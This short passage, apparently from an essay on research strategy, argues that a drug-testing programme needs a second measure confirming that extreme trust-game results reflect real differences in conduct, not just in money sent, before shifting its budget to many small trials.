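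A programme testing forty drugs, or even a few hundred, is far from that point. But a few extreme results on a trust game don't show which kind of tail they came from. Before moving its budget to many small trials, a programme would need evidence from a second measure that its past outliers were also outliers in conduct, not just in the amount of money sent.
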